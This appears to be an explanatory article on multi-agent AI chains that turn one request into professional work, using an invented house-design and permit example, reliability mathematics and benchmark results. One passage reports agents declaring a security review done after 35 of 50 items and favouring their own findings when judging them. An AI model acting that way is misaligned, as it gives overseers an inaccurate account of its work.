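# AI agent chains that carry out professional work from a single command

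## How one command becomes a chain of tasks

An AI agent chain is a group of AI programs that carry out one piece of work from a single request. A person types the request in ordinary language, a scheduling component splits it into tasks, and each program does its task and passes the result on in writing. The programs run on language models, which read and generate text. Software companies already use such chains to write code and do research, and developers have begun to try them on work that usually takes an office of professionals, such as designing a house and preparing its permit application. Three questions remain open: how often the chains finish such work correctly, how a mistake in one task affects the others, and whether a person can supervise the work and take responsibility for the result.

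At the RAISE Summit, an AI conference held in Paris in July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt explained the idea with the example of building a house. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) quotes the example, in which one agent finds a lot, another works out the rules, others design the building and select the contractor, and another, "at least in America", sues the contractor when the house doesn't work. Schmidt claimed that this workflow is "true of every business, every government, and every group human activity". *AI agents are coming to build your homes next year* (The Indian Sun, 2025) gives a longer list of tasks from a discussion shortly before the summit, including negotiating prices, handling permits and checking the builders' progress from photographs. Schmidt expected agents to be able to do all of it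 within a year.

The claim is hard to dispute as a description of how work is organised, since most organisations split jobs among specialists who pass results to one another. It is less certain that an agent can do each step, or that written messages are enough to coordinate the steps. Schmidt gave an example but did not test it. Designing a house is a demanding case because its parts constrain one another. A plan that places the house one foot too close to the boundary can be refused a permit even if the rest of the design is good.

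### The parts of a chain

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until a task is done. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes out some reasoning and requests an action, and the result is added to the text it reads on the next turn, so a surprising result can change the plan without human intervention.

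The loop also needs a way to stop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual exit conditions: a designated final output, a reply that makes no further tool calls, an error, or a limit on the number of turns. A reply without tool calls is an unreliable sign that the work is finished, because the model can stop calling tools when a structural check is only half complete.

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act on the world. A tool call is an agent's request to run other software, such as a search tool, a cost database, a drawing program or a filing portal. The request follows a set format with named fields for the inputs, so the software can parse it. OpenAI's guide separates tools that fetch data from tools that take action, and includes agents that serve as tools for other agents. For a house, the difference between fetching data and taking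 action matters a good deal, because a bad filing reaches an official, whereas a bad search of the land records only wastes a minute.

At each turn, the model has to process everything the loop has produced so far. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers also charge by the token. A window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly 150,000 words, but recall gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic attributes this partly to the way the model relates every token to every other, so that doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. When the window is nearly full, the software can have a model summarise the history and continue from the summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the summary drops a limit the user set at the start, no error appears and all later work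 proceeds without that limit.

These limits are a major reason to use several agents. A single agent that had read the zoning code, the beam tables and the price list would carry all three into every later decision. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes other problems that appear when Claude works too long in one window. It may stop after 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job done, it tends to favour its own findings when asked to judge them, and it gradually drifts from the original goal. Using separate agents, each with its own window and a narrower goal, helps with all of these problems. Each agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps most of the material out of the other agents' windows, but the summary may omit details they need.

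A chain is several agents that use one another's outputs, and its branches may run in parallel. The scheduler splits the command into tasks, assigns and orders them, and joins the results. Many sources call it an orchestrator, and OpenAI's guide calls it a "manager". A worker agent (Anthropic's "subagent") carries out one task from the scheduler. A handoff is the written message an agent uses to pass its work to the next. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a one-way transfer of control in which the second agent takes over the conversation.

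A trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and decisions in one run. Engineers need it because the final answer rarely shows where the run went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes users complaining that the agents missed obvious information. Until they recorded full traces, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor sources or broken tools.

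### One house, worked through

The following example is invented, including the lot, the zoning rules and the prices. An owner types, "a two-bedroom house on my lot for under $250,000, ready for a permit". The lot is 50 feet wide and 100 feet deep.

The command does not specify the number of storeys, whether the $250,000 includes fees, or whether "ready for a permit" means the chain should file the application or only prepare it. A careful scheduler would ask about these points. In this example, the scheduler instead assumes one storey, counts fees in the budget, and treats filing as a separate step that needs the owner's consent. It then draws up a task list.

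| Task | Can start after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | The command | The rules that apply to this lot |
| Design | Zoning | Floor plan and building model |
| Structural check | Design | Beam and foundation sizes, or a list of faults |
| Cost estimate | Design | Itemised total |
| Permit application | All of the above | Completed forms and drawings |
| Filing | Application and the owner's approval | A submitted application |

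The middle column lists the dependencies. Design has to wait for zoning, because zoning rules limit how much of the lot the house can cover. The structural check and the estimate both need a design, but neither needs the other, so they can run at the same time. Filing comes last and is subject to a binding constraint, which is a condition that must be met before an action is allowed. Here, the condition is the owner's approval, so the chain has a checkpoint before filing, where it stops until a person approves, corrects or ends the work.

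The zoning agent looks up the lot, reads the code and sends this handoff to the design agent:

> Design a two-bedroom house for a lot 50 ft wide and 100 ft deep. Keep the house 20 ft from the front and rear lines and 5 ft from each side line. The 5 ft figure is for one-storey houses. The footprint may cover at most 35% of the lot (1,750 sq ft) and the height limit is 28 ft. These figures come from the town zoning code; use no other source for them. Return a building information model with outside dimensions and floor area. Leave structure and cost to other agents.

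A building information model (BIM) is a digital model of a building whose parts carry data such as material, size and fire rating. The message follows Anthropic's advice, from an account of its research system, that each task description needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic's engineers learned this when their lead agent gave shorter instructions. Told only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

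With side yards of 5 feet, the house may be at most 50 − (2 × 5) = 40 feet wide. The design agent uses all of it and draws a single storey of 40 by 28 feet, or 1,120 square feet. The cost agent works from a simple formula, with *F* for the footprint (which drives the cost of foundation and roof) and *A* for the total floor area:

cost = $60 × *F* + $150 × *A* + $32,000

For one storey, *F* and *A* are both 1,120, and the total is $267,200. That is $17,200 too much, so the scheduler sends the job back to the design agent with a request to cut the cost and keep both bedrooms.

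The design agent sensibly proposes two storeys of 36 by 16 feet. This gives slightly more floor area, 1,152 square feet, on a footprint of only 576 square feet, so the house needs far less foundation and roof. The total, including $6,000 for stairs, is $245,360. The structural check passes. The zoning task has been complete since the first pass, so all four tasks that the permit application depends on now have a result, and the scheduler could start the application.

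The application would be for an illegal house. In this town a two-storey house needs side yards of 8 feet, so the house can be at most 34 feet wide, and the new design is 36 feet wide. No agent made a false statement. The 5-foot rule was correct for the design the zoning agent checked, but the redesign made that check out of date.

A deterministic check, which is a test in ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input, can catch this if somebody has set one up. It could compare the design version on each result and block the application if the versions differ. In the example, that check fails, the scheduler runs zoning again, and the design agent changes the plan to 32 by 18 feet. The footprint is the same and each side yard is now 9 feet. But the floors now span 18 feet instead of 16, so the structural check and the estimate have to run again too. Deeper joists add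 $1,500, bringing the final figure to $246,860. The five tasks took twelve agent runs between the command and the owner's checkpoint.

Existing products have to decide which results to throw away. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives a rule for runs that a user stops and relaunches. In the order they started, completed agents return their saved results up to the first agent whose instructions have changed, and that agent and every later one run again. If the owner relaunched the house with new design instructions, the design, the structural check, the estimate and the application would all run again. The zoning agent would return its old answer, because it started before the design agent and its own instructions are the same. A second zoning check after the design would cover the new design, but only if whoever writes the plan includes it.

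### Who decides the next step

Either a programmer writes the plan in code before the run, or a language model decides each step as the results come in. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls the first kind of system a workflow and the second an agent.

Microsoft's *Conductor* (2026) presents an open-source tool for fixed schedulers. The developer writes a text file that names the agents, their instructions and the conditions for passing results between them. In the sample file, an architect agent writes a design document, and a reviewer agent either approves it, which ends the run, or sends it back to the architect. Ordinary software checks the conditions, so routing uses no tokens. A step can also be a plain script or a pause for a human decision, and limits on iterations and running time stop loops that would otherwise continue indefinitely. The developer can preview the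 whole plan before any model runs.

For the house, two lines in such a file would handle most of the routing. One returns the project to design if the estimate exceeds $250,000, and the other sends every new design to zoning, so the zoning check can no longer be out of date. Fixed code makes it easy to guarantee that a step will happen, estimate the cost of a run and reconstruct the run afterwards. It also makes the owner's checkpoint hard to bypass, as long as no worker agent has direct access to the filing tool.

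Fixed code handles unforeseen situations badly. Suppose the land records show a sewer pipe under the middle of the lot. The code has no branch for sewer pipes, so the chain either stops or, worse, carries on. Microsoft acknowledges this weakness and recommends letting a model decide the steps when a task has to change based on what the chain finds, but argues that most of the useful workflows its developers build have a known structure. OpenAI leans the other way, warning in its guide that graphs that specify every branch in advance become cumbersome as the work gets more dynamic.

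Anthropic's research system uses a model as its scheduler. A lead agent reads the question, writes a plan, starts several worker agents in parallel, reads what they return and decides whether to start more. A scheduler like this could respond to the sewer pipe by adding a task nobody had foreseen, such as finding out how far from the pipe the town allows a foundation. But nothing forces it to repeat the zoning check after a redesign. Two runs from the same command may take different paths, so a run that includes the check is weak evidence that the next one will. Early versions of the research system also started as many as 50 worker agents for a simple query, until the engineers added explicit rules to the instructions about how much effort to spend. And because the lead agent waited for each batch of workers to finish, it could not redirect a worker that was pursuing the wrong thing.

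Engineers still disagree about which kind is more reliable. The choice seems to depend on how much of the job's structure is known beforehand. A house is a hard case because the tasks come in nearly the same order every time, but the surprises differ from lot to lot.

Some newer systems combine the two. In SemaClaw, a framework by Zhu and colleagues, a model first draws a graph of the tasks and their dependencies, and a fixed program then executes it. This guards against what they call pseudo-orchestration, in which the supposed scheduler does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that anyone could check. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to its starting point, so it cannot include an arrow from estimate back to design. To return to design, the scheduler has to add a new design task or draw a new graph.

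Claude Code has used a similar division since May 2026, in which Claude writes a script for the task and separate software runs it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (2026) describes tens to hundreds of worker agents running in parallel. The script can contain loops, and depending on the settings, the user sees the planned phases and can read the script before approving it. Anthropic argues that a hand-written scheduler meant for reuse has to cover every edge case and so ends up generic, whereas Claude can write a script for the job at hand. An owner who read the script for the house could notice that no zoning check follows the redesign, but only if they knew that one should.

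### From formal languages to ordinary language

The idea of splitting a request among specialised programs is much older than language models. In the 1990s SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the Open Agent Architecture, which Martin, Cheyer and Moran (1999) describe in *The open agent architecture*. According to SRI International's *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Developer's Guide*, each agent declared its services to a central program, the facilitator. An agent that needed something sent the facilitator a goal, and the facilitator split compound goals into parts, found agents whose declared services matched, and returned the answers. The agents communicated in a formal language that extended Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In that style the zoning result might read `side_yard(lot, storeys(1), feet(5))`. The number of storeys has its own place in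 the expression, and a query that omits that place does not match. The drawback of this strictness was that programmers had to declare every service in advance, in terms that the other agents' programmers also used. SRI International's *How agents took computing to a new era* links the architecture to Apple's Siri through CALO, an assistant project with US defence research funding.

In 2023 several research frameworks replaced those programs with language models that wrote to one another in ordinary language. ChatDev set up an imaginary software company in which language models acted as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and turned a short request into a working program by talking to one another. MetaGPT used similar roles but gave them written operating procedures and had them exchange documents in a fixed format, partly because its designers thought that free conversation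 would distort information. AutoGen, from Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues, was a more general toolkit in which agents, tools and people could join one conversation. This was a large gain over the 1990s systems, because an agent could now use a message that no programmer had planned for. But it could also accept "side yards: 5 feet" without the words about one storey, and design a house on that basis.

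The way messages travel has since become somewhat more formal again. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Lockwood explains in notes on agent infrastructure that a server following the protocol lets agents discover and call its tools and resources. If a county offered its land records this way, the zoning agent could query them without software written just for that county. Agent2Agent, which Google created and the Linux Foundation now owns, is for communication between agents, such as the owner's design agent and an outside engineering firm's agent.

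Neither protocol guarantees that a message is complete or correct. Agent2Agent can deliver the 5-foot figure to the engineering firm unchanged but without its condition. Tool connections have a similar weakness, because an agent chooses among unfamiliar tools by reading their descriptions. Anthropic's engineers found that these descriptions vary widely in quality and that a bad one can lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach.

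## What probability predicts about long chains

The invented house took twelve agent runs to reach the owner's checkpoint, and each run contained several decisions that could have gone wrong. Probability gives a first estimate of how often such a chain finishes correctly. Suppose the job has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, and that nobody repairs anything. The chain then succeeds only if every step does:

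P(chain succeeds) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 30, an agent would finish the house correctly about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). To raise that to 95%, it would have to cut its error rate from one step in 50 to about one in 585.

By the same formula, a small increase in *p* allows a much longer chain. A chain has an even chance of success at about 34 steps if *p* is 0.98, at 69 steps if *p* is 0.99, and at 693 steps if *p* is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks therefore understate progress. A rise from 98% to 99% looks minor on such a test, but it doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success.

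Giving the model fewer steps also improves the odds. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving loops, branches and the order of work to ordinary code, as in a fixed scheduler. If ten of the thirty steps in the house are decisions about what to do next, and code makes them instead, the model completes all of the other twenty about 67% of the time.

### Checkers and votes

If a checker catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.8, it falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the thirty-step chain succeeds about 89% of the time.

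Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, uses an equivalent formula in a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax on cross-border sales. He notes that the repair term covers only errors the checks can detect, so a wrong record passes if it has the right format and cites a plausible rule. Similarly, a checker for the house will probably accept the design agent's mistake if it runs on the same model and reads the same message about 5-foot side yards. If undetected errors like these reduce *d* to 0.3, the chain succeeds only about 66% of the time.

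For a yes-or-no step, such as whether a plan meets the side-yard rule, the chain can instead ask three agents and take the majority answer. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.98 this is 99.88%, and a chain of thirty such steps succeeds about 97% of the time.

That figure holds only if the three agents make their mistakes independently. If half of each agent's errors come from misreadings that all three share, voting cannot remove those errors, so the error rate per step stays just above 1% and the chain succeeds 73% of the time. If the agents share all their errors, the chain succeeds 55% of the time, as it did with one agent, and costs three times as much.

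| Arrangement, with *p* = 0.98 | Error per step | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2% | 55% |
| Checker repairs 30% of errors | 1.4% | 66% |
| Majority of three, half of errors in common | 1.03% | 73% |
| Checker repairs 80% of errors | 0.4% | 89% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 97% |

Real models share many of their errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assumed that each vote reflects a hidden score and estimated the correlation between voters' scores. Three samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among them gained almost nothing. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of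 about 0.6.

Correlation also limits what a larger committee can achieve. In Li and Hai's simplest model, where every voter has accuracy *p* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error of a majority vote approaches a floor as the committee grows:

floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.98 and *ρ* = 0.6, the floor is about 0.4%. With an unlimited number of such voters, the thirty-step chain would succeed about 89% of the time, less often than with three independent voters.

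Questions with more than two possible answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen had the right answer.

Using a checker from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones helped more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so they may be worse at checking one another than their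 scores suggest.

Majority voting may also be the wrong rule. Approving an illegal house is worse than sending a legal one back for another look, so the owner might require all three agents to approve. If each agent independently approves 2% of bad plans and rejects 2% of good ones, requiring unanimity lets through only 8 of every million bad plans but sends back 5.9% of good ones. Li and Hai found that setting the approval threshold by how harmful each mistake is, while accounting for correlated errors, reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting.

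### Where the assumptions fail

Some steps are harder than others, which lowers the chance of a perfect run for a given average accuracy. Suppose 29 steps are 99.9% reliable and one, perhaps interpreting an ambiguous clause in the zoning code, is only 43% reliable. The average is still 98%, but the chain succeeds 42% of the time, compared with 55% if every step were 98% reliable. Voting makes the hard step less reliable, because when three independent agents are each right 43% of the time, the majority is right only 40% of the time.

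Differences in difficulty between jobs raise the average success rate. If half the jobs are easy (99% success per step) and half are hard (97%), the average success rate over thirty steps is 57%, slightly above the 55% for a uniform 98%. The average is higher because mistakes cluster on the hard jobs, leaving more of the easy ones free of errors.

Some errors are also harmless. A misspelt room name, for example, will not stop a permit from being granted. If a quarter of errors are harmless, the thirty-step chain produces an acceptable result 64% of the time. Agents can recover from other errors. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of intermediate failures in multi-agent runs, annotators found that agents corrected 20.3% of the failures themselves and worked around another 14.3%. *pⁿ* underestimates how often a chain succeeds if its agents often recover from errors.

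The repair formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the checker that catches 80% of errors also flags 5% of correct steps. Over thirty steps, it raises an average of about 1.5 false alarms and only 0.5 real ones. Each false alarm sends good work back to an agent, which takes time and gives the agent another chance to spoil it.

A more basic problem is that *pⁿ* treats the job as a list of separate questions, each with its own right answer. The structural agent might hold up the second floor with a wall through the middle of the ground floor, while the design agent might leave the ground floor open. Each output is correct for its own task, but the two can't be built together. Thirty steps form 435 pairs. If 100 of those pairs share a dimension, price or date, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of disagreeing, a chain with no individual mistakes is free of contradictions only 61% of the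 time.

Santos's tax pilot provides some evidence that combining the results of subtasks is hard. When five workers handled one subtask each, 46 of 200 runs ended in a wrong answer. In 39 of those, the first four records were all correct and the error appeared at the last step, where a worker had to reconcile them. When one worker did everything, the first error came at the last step in 33 of 56 wrong runs. The pilot used only 40 synthetic tax cases, so the exact shares matter less than where the errors appeared.

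### The half-life model

Philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to measured results. His data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, whose researchers recorded how agents performed on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Success then falls with task length *t* the way a radioactive substance decays:

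P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The chance of success follows *pⁿ*, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares that chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent is 99% reliable only on tasks up to about one-seventieth of its half-life. If it has a 50% chance of finishing a 35-hour design job, that limit is about half an hour.

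Ord presented constant hazard as a rough fit to one set of tasks, and some of its predictions were already slightly off. Constant hazard implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve suggested that every model's hazard falls during a task. Agents would then do better on very long jobs than constant hazard predicts, and worse on short ones. He also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the task length they predict for 99% reliability.

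The hazard may appear to fall only because harder jobs fail sooner. Suppose half of all jobs have a 1% chance of failing each hour and the other half have a 20% chance. The average hazard starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, most of the hard jobs have failed, so the remaining jobs are mostly easy ones and their average hazard is about 3%, although no job has become safer. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that one cannot distinguish this sorting from a real decline using the curves behind Ord's revision.

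Zhao gets around the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task of double the length. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the long task is riskier than a fresh start, so succeeding twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task of less than double the length. Zhao found no clear case of a falling hazard in METR's data. The hazard appeared to rise for the five leading models in the older data release, but in the newer release this result disappeared when he kept only tasks with measured human times. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute, which would look the same as a rising hazard.

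Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own earlier mistakes, which is a plausible reason for the risk of failure at each step to rise as a chain goes on. Models that reason at length before answering are less affected. The half-life is a usable rule of thumb for planning a chain near 50% success, but none of this work supports a confident forecast at 99%, the success rate a permit application would need.

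### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under good conditions, voting can keep a chain of over a million steps free of errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At one error per thousand moves, a chain without correction has practically no chance of finishing.

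They gave each move to a fresh agent, which saw only the previous move, the position of the disks and the strategy. The system sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If one sample in a thousand is wrong, the system has a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle with a lead of two votes and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method stays affordable for very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. They threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning and tended to be wrong together. One move took 18 votes because some agents kept misreading which disk was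 on top of a peg, but the system made every move correctly.

How well voting works depends on the steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried similar voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 143 moves but only 16% of those with 168. In a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong move. Letting agents work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed raised the success rate on the 168-move puzzles to 56%. Different models also struggled with largely different positions, so mixing models might help more here than it did with legal questions.

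Few steps in a permit application resemble a Hanoi move. Ten agents that each design a two-bedroom house will return ten different plans, several of which may be legal, so no plan gets more than one vote. Voting suits narrower questions, such as which side yard the code requires for two storeys, but somebody first has to break the design into such questions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance and left finding good ways to break up a task to future work. They could also measure the error rate beforehand, because a known procedure gives the right move for every position. For the house, the nearest thing to an answer key is the building official's decision, which comes after filing and may involve judgement.

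### What parallel work can speed up

Voters and other agents that do not need one another's results can work at the same time. How much time this saves depends on the critical path, the series of dependent tasks with the longest total running time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the critical path determines how long the job takes, while every task adds to the cost.

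Suppose zoning takes 10 minutes for the house, design 40, the structural check 20, the estimate 5 and the application 15. One pass contains 90 minutes of work, but it takes 85 minutes because the estimate can run alongside the structural check. A faster cost agent would not shorten the pass, while a design agent that worked twice as fast would save 20 minutes.

The redesigns matter much more. The twelve runs in the example add up to 230 minutes of work, including three designs and two zoning checks. Running the three estimates in parallel brings the elapsed time down to 215 minutes. The scheduler could have rejected the first design as soon as the estimate came in, without waiting for the structural check, saving another 15 minutes.

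Other systems have the same limit. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that scores research papers with up to five workers at once. The estimated speedup for five papers is only 2.9 times, because two earlier stages have to finish before scoring starts. In Santos's pilot, the median time per case rose from 12.1 seconds with one worker to 18.4 seconds with five, because most subtasks had to wait for one another.

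A parallel stage also takes as long as its slowest member. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which gives 4.96 on average instead of 3.5 for a single die. Three voters at every step would make the house slower as well as more expensive, even if they all started together.

The owner's approval is on the critical path too. If the owner takes a day to read the drawings, the 15 minutes saved by running the estimates in parallel will hardly be noticed.

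## How agents perform on whole jobs, alone and in teams

The *pⁿ* formula needs a success rate for each step, which is hard to get for a job like designing a house. A more direct approach is to give agents whole jobs and count how many they finish to a professional standard.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test made of 240 projects that people have already done for money. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, computer-aided design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional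 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority accepts the agent's work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the evaluators judge each delivery as a whole. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every delivery that passed.

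In October 2025 Manus, the best of the six agents tested, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper jobs. By July 2026 the best completion rate was 16.1%, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1.

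Better models only partly explain the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes pairing the newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Scaffolding already made a difference in 2025, when GPT-5 completed four projects with a command-line setup but only two when operating a computer through the screen.

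The automation rate combines all kinds of work, so it gives no separate success rate for house designs. But some failures in 2025 were close to the house example, with agents producing floor plans that did not match the client's sketches and 3D views that showed the same house differently from one picture to the next. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of deliveries were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 15% contradicted themselves. Some deliveries had more than one of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant inspecting a building model or playing a game. Current agents must have overcome many of these problems to complete 41% of the projects.

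Designing a house for a permit is harder than these projects in several ways. The owner of the lot typed one sentence, whereas the index's briefs came from the freelancers who did the original jobs and contain what a professional needed to know. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose quality only becomes clear later. Evaluators spend about 11 minutes on a delivery, which is enough to notice a missing bedroom but perhaps not a side yard that is one foot too narrow. However, Mazeika and colleagues dropped most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, so the index probably understates how much freelance work agents can do overall.

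Anthropic's page also has scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work that marks each delivery against a rubric, or list of criteria.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% |

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the rubric score rose by less than 5 points, while the automation rate more than doubled. The two tests use different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect such a gap if a rubric gives credit for each requirement and a client rejects the whole job for one serious fault. By the *pⁿ* formula, raising an agent's success rate on each of ten requirements from 90% to 95% raises its chance of meeting all ten from 35% to 60%, and for a permit application the share of complete successes is what matters.

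### Succeeding on every repeat

The automation rate comes from one delivery per project. A firm that designs houses every week also needs to know whether an agent will repeat a success on the same kind of job.

One measure of an agent's consistency is the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all *k* attempts. If its average success rate on a single attempt is *p*, and attempts at the same task are independent, this share lies between *pᵏ* and *p*. It is *pᵏ* when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and *p* when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. With *p* = 60% and three attempts, the range is 22% to 60%.

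*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from ReliabilityBench, a test that Gupta published in early 2026. Agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts were consistent across repeated trials only 25% of the time. If "consistent" means success every time, there must have been at least three trials, since two would give a rate of at least 36%. With exactly three, 25% is close to the lowest possible rate, which would mean that on most tasks the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The current leading models are newer than these agents and may be more consistent.

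An unreliable agent is still useful if somebody can recognise a good result. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, three independent attempts will produce at least one success 94% of the time. The owner of the lot would then have three house designs and need a way to check which are legal.

### A controlled comparison of teams

None of these scores separates the model's ability from the benefit of teamwork. The Remote Labor Index allows any arrangement of agents, and Claude Fable 5.2 can start worker agents itself.

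In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of having agents work in a team. For the revised version, they tested nine models on four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and eight of those models on two more, because Anthropic had retired the ninth by then. They tested each model in five arrangements on each benchmark, for a total of 260 configurations. All of the models are now old. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

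The five arrangements had the same instructions, the same tools and the same overall computing budget. A team therefore had to divide among its members what the single agent had to itself. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a scheduler assigns the work and checks the results, as in the house example.
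- **Decentralised:** agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a scheduler is in charge, but workers can also write to each other directly.

The results depended heavily on the task. This table shows changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

| Tasks | One agent's success | Change with a central scheduler | Change with independent agents |
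|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralised teams did best at web research, where they outperformed a single agent by 9.2%, and office work, where they did so by 5.6%. In the Minecraft tasks, where an agent crafts an object from the materials it has, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The software and command-line results are less certain because each configuration covered only 20 tasks.

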